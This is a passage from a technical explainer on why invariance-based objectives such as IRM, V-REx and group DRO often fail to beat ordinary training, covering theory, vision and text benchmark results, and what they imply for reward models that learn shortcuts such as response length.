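where ε > 1 sets the size of the balls. With 100 environmental features and ε = 2, that is fewer than four examples in a million. The gradient penalty shrinks with the square of this share, so the objective hardly registers the difference. A new environment far enough from all the training environments has nearly all its data outside the balls, and there the predictor is ERM. If the shortcuts also reverse strongly enough, its error rate can exceed 97%.

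This existence proof shows that the objective permits such a predictor, but not that gradient descent will find one. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, add that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorize them. That caveat is less reassuring for text than it might be elsewhere, because a question from a web forum rarely looks like a prompt written by a paid labeller, and a language model could easily learn to treat the two sources differently.

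The direct repair is to collect more environments, or more varied ones. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that once the environments nearly cover everything deployment might bring, ERM or DRO should do about as well as IRM. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, instead try to get more out of the environments that a developer already has. V-REx can extrapolate because the loss on a mixture of environments is the same mixture of their losses. IRMv1's penalty squares an average, so it lacks this property. Yoshida and Slavakis square the slope on each example first and average afterwards, which for the Bradley–Terry loss gives

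J_e = average over e of ( m·σ(−m) )².

They then penalize the largest weighted sum of the J_e, with negative weights allowed as in minimax REx. A second version penalizes the sum of the J_e plus their variance. Both give more weight to small differences between similar environments, which restores some of the penalty on shortcuts. However, when the labels are noisy, J_e isn't zero even for an invariant model. The quality-only model in the length example has an IRMv1 penalty of zero, but its J_e is 0.23 in both environments. A heavy penalty therefore shrinks every margin, including those based on quality.

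A reward model fine-tuned from a large language model almost certainly meets this failure condition, because its comparisons usually come from a few sources and its features can encode many cues.

### IRMv1 can accept a shortcut that IRM rejects

IRMv1 tests only the scale of the scores, and Kamath and colleagues found that a shortcut can pass this test even with unlimited data and any number of environments. They used two binary cues, and one of their cases matches the length example except that the better response wins 95% of comparisons instead of 75%. The longer response still wins 90% in one training environment, 80% in the other and 10% in deployment.

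Let the margin be a weight on quality plus a weight on length, with each cue counting +1 if it favours the preferred response and −1 if it doesn't. The three objectives then give these models and losses:

| Objective | Weight on quality | Weight on length | Loss, 90% environment | Loss, 80% environment | Loss, deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2.94 | 1.73 | 0.122 | 0.162 | 0.442 |
| IRM | 2.94 | 0 | 0.199 | 0.199 | 0.199 |
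| IRMv1, very large λ | 2.94 | 2.04 | 0.119 | 0.169 | 0.522 |

IRMv1 gives length more weight than ERM does, and its loss in deployment is higher. To see how this model passes the test, take the pairs in which labellers preferred the longer response. In 95% of them, the preferred response was also better, and the margin is 2.94 + 2.04 = 4.98. In the other 5%, it was worse, and the margin is −0.90. The average of m·σ(−m) is

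0.95 × 0.0339 − 0.05 × 0.6435 = 0.

In the pairs where the shorter response won, the margins are 0.90 and −4.98, and the average is again zero:

0.95 × 0.2606 − 0.05 × 4.951 = 0.

The penalty's average is zero in both groups, so it's zero in every mixture of them, however often longer responses win. Environments with other rates therefore add no new constraint to IRMv1. Among the models with zero penalty, IRMv1 selects the one with the lowest training loss, which uses length.

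IRM with an unrestricted head rejects the same model. In pairs where one response is better but shorter, the model scores that response 0.90 higher. The response wins 68% of the time in the first environment and 83% in the second. Unlike a multiplier, which scales all the scores together, an unrestricted head can adjust this one score to suit each environment, so no single head is best in both.

All three models have the same accuracy, 95%, because quality has the largest weight in each and so decides every pair. An accuracy test on these pairs would not reveal the failure, but training a policy on the scores would, because padding a response until it is the longer one still raises its score.

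The squared loss shows where the unwanted solutions come from. Let the invariant cue be wrong with probability α and the shortcut with probability β_e, and write a = 1 − 2α and b_e = 1 − 2β_e. A predictor with weights w₁ and w₂ passes the test in environment e if

w₁² + w₂² + 2·w₁·w₂·a·b_e = w₁·a + w₂·b_e.

Subtracting this equation for one environment from the same equation for another leaves w₂·(2·w₁·a − 1) = 0. Either w₂ is zero, which is the solution we want, or w₁ = 1/(2a) and w₂ = ±√(1/2 − 1/(4a²)). The square root is real only if α is below 14.6% or, by symmetry, above 85.4%. For the logistic loss, the lower cutoff is 7.7%. The invariant cue therefore has to be very reliable for this failure to occur, so it doesn't occur in the original example, where quality predicts only 75% of choices. Kamath and colleagues also found a milder version of the problem in trained networks. They used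 images of coloured digits, with settings that should have made IRMv1 worse than ERM. The two did about equally well with the standard architecture, but a network that processed digit and colour separately showed the predicted failure more clearly.

They also found that exact invariance is fragile when the data are finite. They took three environments in which the invariant cue is wrong 25% of the time and changed that rate to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, with similarly small changes to the shortcut. The only predictor that then passes the exact invariance test in all three gives every input a score of zero. IRMv1 with a modest λ tolerates such noise, but as λ grows it abruptly switches to the zero predictor.

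The other problem affects even the unrestricted version of IRM. Several predictors can be invariant, and IRM picks the one with the lowest training loss. In one construction, one invariant predictor has a loss of 0.47 in every environment, and another has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ, where θ varies between environments. If θ is negative in every training environment, IRM picks the second predictor, whose worst-case loss is no better than that of always predicting zero.

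Replacing IRMv1's single multiplier with the whole output layer wouldn't fix the test. Kamath and colleagues prove that linear heads of any width allow exactly the same predictors as a multiplier if the representation is unrestricted. Fixing the test requires a nonlinear head, which the game version of IRM allows. With sufficiently flexible heads, that version would restore the full condition. For finite samples, Kamath and colleagues suggest requiring the shared head to be only nearly optimal in each environment, but they leave open how to train such a model.

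The noise in human comparisons probably prevents this exact failure in reward models, though it may still occur when the comparisons have checkable answers. Either way, a test that checks only one number per environment is a weak constraint on a large language model.

### Shifts that leave the labelling rule unchanged

Sometimes IRM fails to beat ERM because ERM has no bias to correct. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, divide shifts according to why a feature correlates with the label. Suppose the target Y depends on a cause X₁ plus noise, and consider a second feature X₂:

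- Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the expected label for any given input doesn't. X₂ may become more or less common, but it is independent of the noise in Y.
- With a confounder, some hidden factor affects both X₂ and Y. X₂ then carries information about the noise.
- An anti-causal feature is an effect of the label: X₂ equals Y plus noise of its own.

Under covariate shift, the best predictor from all the features is the same in every environment and so satisfies IRM's constraint. IRM and ERM therefore both converge to it. Ahuja and colleagues prove that the two methods also need similar amounts of data. For a large class of models, IRM's bound on the sample size is higher by (8L²/ν²)·log 2, where L is the largest possible loss and ν is the permitted excess loss. This difference doesn't grow with the size of the model class. The proof assumes that the class contains this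 best predictor and that every environment covers the same range of inputs.

IRM does better than ERM under the other two kinds of shift. ERM keeps using X₂ however much data it has, because X₂ improves predictions in training. IRM gets within about √ε of the right predictor with on the order of 1/ε² samples. But this guarantee covers only linear and polynomial relationships, and with n input features and a polynomial of degree p, the number of environments has to grow as n^p. With 100 features and degree 2, that is on the order of 10,000 environments.

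Ahuja and colleagues tested the distinction on four versions of Colored MNIST, the coloured-digit test that the length example is based on. In all four, colour can help predict the label in training but is misleading in testing, although in the purely confounded version it helps only in combination with the digit. In the covariate-shift version, the digit determines the label exactly, so colour adds nothing once the model can recognise the digit, and IRM and ERM did about equally well. IRM did better on the other three, but in the purely confounded version it was only slightly better than guessing, with an error rate of 45%, compared with 50% for guessing and 70% for ERM.

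Preference data doesn't fit neatly into one of these categories. The length example behaves like the anti-causal case because the errors in its two cues are independent given the label, which is part of why IRM does well there. Real labellers, however, read the responses before choosing, so length can't be an effect of their choice. An invariance penalty also can't remove a bias that every source of labels shares. If labellers everywhere like long answers to the same degree, length is a stable part of the labelling rule, and IRM will keep it, just as ERM does.

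Confounding is also possible. Suppose labellers check facts that the reward model can't, and writers who get their facts right also tend to write more. Length then helps the model predict accuracy better than it could from the content alone, and how much it helps may vary by source.

Pure covariate shift does not require a modified penalty, because a wider range of prompts and responses helps ERM and IRM alike. A reward model faces pure covariate shift when the same kind of rater judges new prompts or newly worded answers by the same standard, but not when the raters or their standards change. If the labels are biased, only different labels will help.

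### Large models that fit every training pair

These objectives stop affecting training once a model fits every training pair. Yoshida and Slavakis show this for IRMv1, which penalizes the squared slope of the loss in each environment. If the training losses add up to at most δ, each squared slope is at most 2Lδ, where L limits how fast the slope can change. This is because a loss can't go below zero, so it can't be falling steeply where it's close to zero. The bound holds whether the model reached that loss by judging quality, by relying on length or by memorizing the pairs. Yoshida and Slavakis argue that many later variants of IRM share this weakness.

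Sagawa and colleagues saw the effect in group DRO. They fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, on MultiNLI, a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A model can use words such as "never" as a shortcut for predicting "contradicts". When trained to convergence, both ERM and group DRO reached at least 99% accuracy on every training group. On test data, worst-group accuracy was 65.7% for ERM and 66.4% for group DRO.

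*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this result. The proof covers any algorithm that repeatedly updates a model on a weighted average of the training losses, even if the weights change during training. This includes group DRO and importance weighting, which gives each group a fixed weight, usually to make small groups count as much as large ones.

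The simplest case is a linear model with squared loss, more parameters than examples, and linearly independent inputs. Each gradient step adds some combination of the training inputs to the parameters. Reweighting the examples changes the combination, but the total change to the parameters stays in the space that the training inputs span. Only one set of parameters reachable this way fits every label, so if the training error goes to zero, every weighting arrives at the same model. Zhai and colleagues checked this on six handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, and found that ERM, importance weighting and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

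With the logistic loss, and so with the Bradley–Terry loss, a linear model's parameters never converge, because larger margins always lower the loss a little more. But their direction converges to the one that maximizes the smallest training margin. This direction again doesn't depend on the weights, provided that the weights converge to values above zero.

The exponential tail of the loss explains this. For large margins, −log σ(m) is close to e^(−m), so multiplying a pair's weight by 10 has the same effect as reducing its margin by ln 10, or 2.3. Once margins reach the hundreds, a shift of 2.3 hardly matters. (For a reward model, this describes training only the output layer on fixed features, with no regularization, for a very long time.)

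Regularization has little effect unless it stops the model from fitting the training data. For wide neural networks with squared loss, Zhai and colleagues prove that if the regularized model can still get its training loss below ε, its outputs on new inputs differ from those of unregularized ERM by only about √ε.

Sagawa and colleagues found that when they stopped training BERT early, worst-group accuracy rose to 77.7% with group DRO but stayed at 66.0% with ERM. Group DRO's average accuracy was 1.4 points lower than ERM's. A model that can't fit all its training data will be less accurate on some of it, and the group weights influence which part. Without them, it is often the smallest group. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, a heavy penalty on large parameters raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 41.1% to 86.7% but lowered ERM's from 41.1% to 37.8%. The same kind of penalty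 didn't help BERT, so for language models this evidence supports early stopping but not regularization in general.

Strong regularization thus restores the influence of the weights, at some cost in fit. Zhai and colleagues describe other ways to do it:

- A developer can replace the exponential tail of the loss with a polynomial one, such as 1/m. Multiplying a pair's weight by 10 then has the same effect on the gradient as dividing its margin by √10, or about 3.2. That remains a large change however big the margins get, so the final model depends on the weights again.
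- Classifiers can require larger margins on smaller groups. Multiplying the outputs by a group-specific factor changes the final model, whereas adding a constant to them affects only the path that training takes.
- Since the final model depends on the training examples and the starting point, more data or better pretraining can improve it without any weights at all.

Zhai and colleagues acknowledge two limits to the theory. It covers only linear models and very wide networks, which behave almost like linear ones, and it assumes that training continues indefinitely. Sagawa and colleagues mention that developers usually fine-tune language models for a small, fixed number of passes over the data, because average accuracy levels off quickly. A large reward model has enough parameters to fit even the noisy comparisons, but it meets the theory's assumption about training only if the developer trains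 it long enough to do so.

### Matched features with mismatched labels

Domain-adversarial training and other matching methods can fail even when they make the source and target features look identical. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) gives a one-dimensional example in which perfect matching guarantees failure.

Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 above −1/2. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 below 3/2. A classifier that outputs 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 is always right in both domains. Shifting the source inputs up by 1 and the target inputs down by 1 spreads both evenly between 0 and 1, so the feature distributions match perfectly. But a feature of 0.8 now has label 1 in the source and label 0 in the target. Any classifier that uses these features is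 wrong in exactly one domain for each feature value, so its two error rates add up to 1, and reducing its source error increases its target error by the same amount.

A perfect classifier was possible on the original inputs but not after matching, and the developer could not have detected this from the unlabelled target data. The same could happen to a reward model if good answers are the longer ones in the source domain and the shorter ones in the target domain, and matching removes whatever distinguishes the two domains.

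Matching also fails when the proportions of the labels differ, even if the labelling rule is stable. Suppose half of the source responses are acceptable and 90% of the target responses are. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, any classifier calls the same share of responses acceptable in both. Since the true shares differ by 40 percentage points, its two error rates must add up to at least 40%. Zhao and colleagues proved a bound for two labels that also covers imperfect matching, and Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, extended it to any number of labels:

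source error + target error ≥ ½ · ( √D(labels) − √D(features) )².

Here D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the distributions in the two domains differ. The bound applies when the labels differ at least as much as the features. As matching reduces D(features), the lower bound on error rises. But the bound is loose, and with perfect matching in the example it guarantees only that the combined error is at least about 5%.

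Comparisons partly avoid this problem. Swapping the two responses swaps the label, so the labels of pairs are always balanced. But DIAL, the domain-adversarial method for reward models, matches the embeddings of individual responses, and the share of good responses can differ between domains. Perfect matching then forces the scores to have the same distribution in both domains, even if the target responses are much better. The reward model might still rank the responses to each prompt correctly, which is enough for best-of-n sampling, but its scores would no longer be comparable across domains.

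Tachet des Combes and colleagues propose matching the features separately for each label, so that acceptable source responses look like acceptable target responses, and unacceptable ones look like unacceptable ones. They call this condition generalized label shift. If it holds, the source and target errors add up to at most twice the source error on the label where the classifier does worst, so a classifier that does well on every source label also does well on the target.

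The target has no labels, so they can't impose the condition directly. Instead, they weight each source label by its share in the target divided by its share in the source, and match the target features to the weighted source features. They estimate the weights from the classifier's mistakes. Suppose the classifier is right 80% of the time on both acceptable and unacceptable source responses, and calls 74% of target responses acceptable. If a share s of target responses is really acceptable, then

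0.8·s + 0.2·(1 − s) = 0.74,

which gives s = 0.9. The weights are therefore 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for acceptable responses and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for the rest.

This is somewhat circular, because the estimate is reliable only if generalized label shift already holds. Tachet des Combes and colleagues show that matching the weighted features guarantees generalized label shift if the two labels occupy separate regions of the feature space and those regions are the same in both domains. The reweighting therefore corrects for a change in label proportions, but not for a change in the rule that relates inputs to labels. In the one-dimensional example, half of the inputs have label 1 in each domain, so both weights equal 1 and the method changes nothing.

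A reward model trained with feature matching meets this failure condition whenever the target domain's raters apply a different standard. It may also meet the condition when the target policy simply writes better responses, at least for the absolute level of its scores.

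## What happened on vision benchmarks?

Most early tests of IRM, V-REx and group DRO used image classifiers. Images suit these tests because a researcher can add a shortcut to a picture, choose how well it predicts the label, and reverse that relationship in the test set. The objectives did best on datasets with one known shortcut that fails for some or all of the test images. On more varied collections of photographs and drawings, ordinary training did about as well as the objectives, and researchers disagree about whether this is due to the objectives or the datasets.

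### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues made Colored MNIST from a standard collection of handwritten digits. The task is to tell digits 0–4 from 5–9. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so even a model that recognised every digit would score only 75%, and then coloured each image red or green. Colour, like length in the earlier example, agrees with the label in 80% of images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of test images.

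| Training method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Minimizing the worse environment's loss | 88.9% | 22.3% |
| IRM (IRMv1) | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| V-REx | 71.5% | 68.7% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

ERM relies on colour and does far worse than guessing when the link between colour and label reverses. IRM comes within about six points of a network that never sees colour, and V-REx within about four. Minimizing the worse environment's loss barely helps, as expected from the length example. Arjovsky and colleagues note that IRM's network isn't perfectly invariant. At very high and low scores, where there are few images, the chance that an image with a given score has a given label still varies between environments.

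A serious weakness of these results is that IRM's settings, including its penalty weight, were tuned on the test environment and then reused in the V-REx run. The settings matter a great deal. In three variants of Colored MNIST, the training environments also differed in their mix of classes, digits or shades. When that difference was large, none of 340 random combinations of settings got IRM above chance, and only 2% to 24% of them did so for V-REx.

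### Waterbirds and CelebA

Group DRO's best-known successes are on two datasets where the shortcut fails for a small minority of the training images. Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) lists 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land, so the background matches the bird in 95% of the training images. In CelebA, the task is to tell blond hair from dark hair, and the shortcut is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs show blond men.

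Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a common image network, in three ways. They chose each method's settings separately, using validation data with group labels.

| Training method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.0% | 63.7% | 94.9% | 47.8% |
| Sampling every group equally often | 95.1% | 88.0% | 92.9% | 83.3% |
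| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 28 points on Waterbirds and 41 on CelebA, but lowered average accuracy by 3.5 and 2 points. Equal sampling, which needs the same group labels but no new objective, achieved almost nine-tenths of each worst-group gain.

Most of this depended on the strong regularization that group DRO needs. With default settings, group DRO had no advantage over ERM on CelebA, but on Waterbirds its worst-group accuracy was 76.9%, against 60.0% for ERM. Both Waterbirds networks fitted every training image and still differed, so the theoretical result that every weighting ends at the same model doesn't describe them exactly. Multiplying the usual penalty on large weights by 10,000 raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 84.6%. Accuracy on the smallest group was still 15.4 points lower on test images than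 on training images, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Adding a correction for group size, C/√n_g, raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. Early stopping without the heavy penalty gave worst-group accuracy of 86.0% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA.

Regularization without group DRO did even more harm on Waterbirds than on CelebA. ERM's worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3% with the strong penalty and to 6.7% with early stopping. Comparing ERM and group DRO at the same strong penalty therefore exaggerates the benefit of group DRO, so the table shows each method at its own best settings.

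### DomainBed

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of methods for training on several domains and testing on a new one, often with different networks and different ways of choosing settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine of them under the same conditions. Its test suite, DomainBed, has seven datasets. Two are synthetic (Colored MNIST and a set of rotated digits), and the other five contain real images from several domains. PACS, for example, has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Each run holds out one domain for testing and trains on the rest. The nine methods include ERM, IRM, group DRO with domains as the groups, and several kinds of feature matching.

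Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method and test domain, and repeated the entire study three times, which came to 45,900 trained networks. They also chose the best settings in three different ways:

| Data used to choose settings | All seven datasets: ERM | IRM | Group DRO | Colored MNIST only: ERM | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from the training domains | 67.0% | 66.0% | 65.5% | 52.0% | 51.8% | 52.0% |
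| One training domain at a time, held out | 63.8% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 34.2% | 36.3% | 32.2% |
| Images from the test domain | 68.9% | 69.2% | 68.4% | 58.5% | 70.2% | 61.2% |

No method beat ERM's overall average by more than a point under any of the three rules. IRM's small lead in the last row comes entirely from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, IRM averaged 1.8 points lower than ERM, even though both had access to the test domain. In a later run on four of the datasets, with settings chosen on the training domains, V-REx scored within a point of ERM on each.

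ERM had looked worse in earlier papers partly because researchers had put less work into it. With a larger network, more data augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes) and careful tuning, ERM scored 85.7% on PACS, compared with 84.5% for the best published method. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concede that other methods might also improve with the same changes, but they applied those changes to all nine methods in their own comparison.

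### Tuning without the test data

IRM's 12-point lead on Colored MNIST disappears when the settings are chosen using data from the training environments. That data contains the shortcut, so models that use the shortcut score higher on it, however good the training objective is. In the earlier Colored MNIST results, IRM's network scored 70.8% in the training environments and ERM's scored 87.4%. A developer who compares the two on held-out images from those environments will see ERM ahead by almost 17 points and choose it. A developer who compares several IRM networks the same way will choose the one with the weakest penalty.

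Choosing settings on the test domain solves this by supplying labelled examples in which the shortcut fails. But in a real deployment, the developer wouldn't have those examples, or could train on them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed only 20 evaluations on the test domain, one for each combination of settings, and still don't consider the results a valid benchmark. Settings can instead be chosen by holding out one training domain at a time, but on Colored MNIST this leaves a single environment to train on, so the variance in V-REx is always zero and IRM has no second environment to compare. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete until its inventors say how to choose its settings.

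The 52% in the first row is an average over three choices of test environment. When the reversed environment is one of the two used for training, colour agrees with the label in only 45% or 50% of the pooled images. ERM then gains little from using colour and can score close to the greyscale network's 73%. When the reversed environment is the test environment, a network that follows colour scores about 10%. Two scores of 73% and one of 10% average to 52%, and all nine methods scored between 51.5% and 52.0%.

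*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports the same pattern, with high accuracy in the two similar environments and poor accuracy in the reversed one. Adding an environment where colour agrees with the label 70% of the time, which only weakens the shortcut, left accuracy in the worst environment far below the others. Adding a second environment in which colour is reversed, which contradicts the shortcut, brought the worst accuracy much closer to the others for all the baseline methods.

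A reward-model developer makes the same mistake by picking the version with the highest accuracy on held-out comparisons from the same sources as the training data. If longer answers won 85% of those comparisons, this selection favours versions that reward length. To detect this, the developer needs comparisons in which the better answer is shorter, like the hard ones in RM-Bench.

### Does group DRO beat balanced data?

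Waterbirds and CelebA provide group labels for the validation images, which avoids the tuning problem because a researcher can choose the model with the best worst-group accuracy. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) asked how much of group DRO's success would remain if simpler methods were also tuned with these labels. They tried 50 random combinations of settings for every method, ran each five times, and chose the settings and the stopping point by worst-group validation accuracy.

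| Training method | Group labels in training? | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 85.5% ± 1.0 | 79.7% ± 3.7 |
| Sampling both classes equally often | No | 86.1% ± 0.7 | 82.9% ± 2.2 |
| Sampling every group equally often | Yes | 87.6% ± 1.6 | 84.3% ± 1.8 |
| Cutting every group to the size of the smallest | Yes | 89.1% ± 1.1 | 85.6% ± 2.3 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1% ± 3.4 | 86.9% ± 1.1 |

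Group DRO's lead over ERM shrank from 28 points to 1.6 on Waterbirds and from 41 points to 7.2 on CelebA. Group DRO scored slightly lower than in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, but most of the change came from ERM, which scored 22 points higher on Waterbirds and 32 points higher on CelebA. The most likely reason is that the hyperparameter search covered learning rates and batch sizes as well as regularization and stopping times.

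Cutting every group to the size of the smallest is crude but works well. On Waterbirds it keeps 224 of the 4,795 training images, and on CelebA about 3% of them. The label and the shortcut are uncorrelated in the remaining images, so training with ERM no longer rewards using the shortcut. An epoch (one pass over the training data) also takes about an eighth of the time that group DRO needs, averaged over the study's four datasets. Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying this method first. They found that it depends less on regularization and stays stable over long training, whereas balanced sampling can lose its benefit. That fits the theory that reweighting stops mattering once a network fits its training data, since removing examples changes the data the network has to fit.

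Worst-group accuracy fell when the group labels were removed from the validation data and models were chosen by average accuracy instead. Averaged over the four datasets, two of which are text, it fell from 80.5% to 65.6% for group DRO, from 73.5% to 57.9% for ERM, and from 78.8% to 68.4% for cutting the groups to equal size. So ERM with group labels only for validation did better than group DRO with group labels only for training. A developer who can label a cue on a few thousand examples should probably use those labels for validation first.

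Group DRO did keep a clear lead on one of the text datasets, so balancing doesn't account for everything it does.

### Retraining only the last layer

Invariance-based objectives change how all of a network's layers train, to stop it from relying on a shortcut. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found that much of this change may be unnecessary. They trained networks with ERM on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird 50%, 95% or 100% of the time. They tested each network on the usual mixed images and on birds against a plain grey background.

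| Background matches bird in training | Worst group, usual images | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network in the last row was trained on no images of birds on the wrong background. It misclassified most images in its worst group, yet it recognised birds almost perfectly when the background was removed. It had learned what the birds look like, but its last layer gave the background too much weight. The scores on Waterbirds are close to the sum of one part from the bird and one from the background.

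To reduce a network's reliance on shortcuts, Kirichenko and colleagues train it with ERM, freeze everything except the last layer, and refit that layer on a small held-out set with equal numbers of images from every group. The refit is ordinary logistic regression and takes minutes. This method matched or beat the best existing methods on standard shortcut benchmarks, but it worked considerably less well when they refit the layer on images the network had already trained on.

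Refitting the last layer does not always recover the real features. Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch on images with an easy shortcut in the top half (a handwritten 0 or 1) and the real object in the bottom half. When the shortcut was right 95% or 99% of the time, a refitted last layer could identify the object with high accuracy. Even when the shortcut was always right, this worked if the object was a digit or an item of clothing, although the original network scored 0% on its worst group. But when the objects were cars and trucks, which are much harder to learn than a 0 or a 1, the perfect shortcut kept the network from learning the real features.

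Reward models also end in a linear layer, so the method would be easy to apply to them. But it needs balanced examples, so someone has to identify the shortcut first. IRM and V-REx don't require that, so they may still be useful when the shortcut is unknown.

### Do the benchmarks contain a shortcut that reverses?

Defenders of invariance-based objectives can reasonably reply to the DomainBed results that a method for removing harmful shortcuts can't show a benefit on data that has none. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves point out that in every DomainBed dataset except Colored MNIST, the domain changes what the images look like but probably not how they relate to labels. For example, a cartoon dog and a photographed dog are both labeled "dog". This is close to covariate shift, under which theory predicts that IRM and ERM will perform about equally.

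*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) turned this objection into a test. On many benchmarks, models that are more accurate on data like their training data are also more accurate on the shifted test data, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". This pattern shouldn't appear if shortcuts lower accuracy on the shifted data, because they raise accuracy on data like the training data. The paper derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal a model's reliance on shortcuts, and shows that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold.

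Salaudeen and colleagues then audited leading datasets, including image datasets from DomainBed and from WILDS, a collection that uses shifts from real applications. Most still showed accuracy on the line, so they consider those datasets misspecified as tests of robustness to shortcuts. They attribute ERM's frequent first place on such benchmarks to the test data. To find better datasets, they suggest looking for events that change a correlation naturally, such as a pandemic.

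Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), a report on the study, gives a medical example of the missing kind of shift. A network trained to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays learned to detect chest tubes instead, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. It would therefore miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

Average scores can also hide a shortcut that reverses for only some of the test data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, used a gradient-based method to search widely used benchmarks for such subsets. They found coherent groups of test examples, sometimes more than half of the test set, on which models with higher ordinary accuracy did worse. A search for such examples will tend to find some, so the size and coherence of the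 subsets are stronger evidence than their existence. Even so, equal average scores are weak evidence that shortcuts do no harm.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu et al., 2025) found that noisy labels combined with irrelevant features can be enough to break the link between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. Human preference labels are much noisier than image labels, so the link seen on vision benchmarks may not hold for reward models.

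Newer experiments fit the defenders' account. Yoshida and Slavakis compared methods on two datasets where a colour shortcut reverses and two where the style or source of the images changes:

| Training method | Colored MNIST | Colored FashionMNIST | PACS | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9% | 28.4% | 76.7% | 57.7% |
| IRMv1 | 64.7% | 74.3% | 75.5% | 58.4% |
| IRMv1 with their variance penalty | 68.1% | 74.8% | 75.9% | 58.4% |

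IRMv1 adds 34 and 46 points where the shortcut reverses and makes almost no difference elsewhere. Yoshida and Slavakis also tracked the penalty over the last 50 epochs on Colored MNIST. IRMv1's penalty fell almost to zero, but its test accuracy stayed below that of their own versions, whose penalties remained higher. A small training penalty therefore did not guarantee an invariant network.

Invariance training doesn't always produce a large gain, even when the link between colour and label reverses. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) reports much smaller differences on another version of Colored MNIST. With 500 training images, IRM scored 72.0% on shifted data and ERM 69.0%, a gap not much larger than the variation between runs. With 2,000 images, the scores were 91.0% and 90.0%. A greyscale network reached 93.0% there, so the digit's shape must predict the label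 far more accurately than in the original design, where it was right 75% of the time. ERM therefore has less to gain from colour. According to the paper, results differ between benchmarks because Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA have simple shortcuts that shift strongly, while the shifts in DomainBed-style data are subtle and involve many features at once.

The defence explains why DomainBed shows no benefit, but it doesn't show that invariance training helps. The clearest gains still come from datasets with artificial colours or labelled groups. The gains on artificial colours required settings that a developer couldn't have chosen without test data, and balancing the data does nearly as well when the groups are labelled. Whether these objectives help reward models therefore depends largely on how the data shifts in deployment. New topics and wording resemble the shifts in DomainBed.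 A policy that learns to pad its answers creates a shift like the one in Colored MNIST, because it makes long answers more common where length no longer indicates quality.

### What pretraining changes

The DomainBed scores from 2020 are now mainly of historical interest, because developers start from networks trained on far more varied data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann et al., 2025) points out that web-scale datasets cover so many domains that they may already include the test domain. A network that classifies sketches well after fine-tuning on photographs may have seen many sketches during pretraining. High scores are then weak evidence that the fine-tuning objective helped, and the old benchmarks no longer test generalization to unseen domains as intended.

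Broad pretraining probably reduces the problem of unfamiliar inputs, for language models as well as image networks, but it does less about shortcuts in the fine-tuning data. The Waterbirds networks that Kirichenko and colleagues studied were pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, and could recognise the birds almost perfectly. They still relied on the background, because it usually matched the type of bird in the 4,795 images used for fine-tuning.

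## What happened on language benchmarks?

Text classifiers resemble reward models more closely than image classifiers do, because most are pretrained language models with a new output layer, fine-tuned on human labels. IRM almost completely removed a very simple text classifier's reliance on an artificial shortcut. With BERT and naturally occurring shortcuts, it gained about two points on the hardest examples but lost accuracy on the rest. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 11 and 14 points on two datasets with labelled groups, but it didn't help when examples were grouped only by author.

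### A punctuation mark as the shortcut

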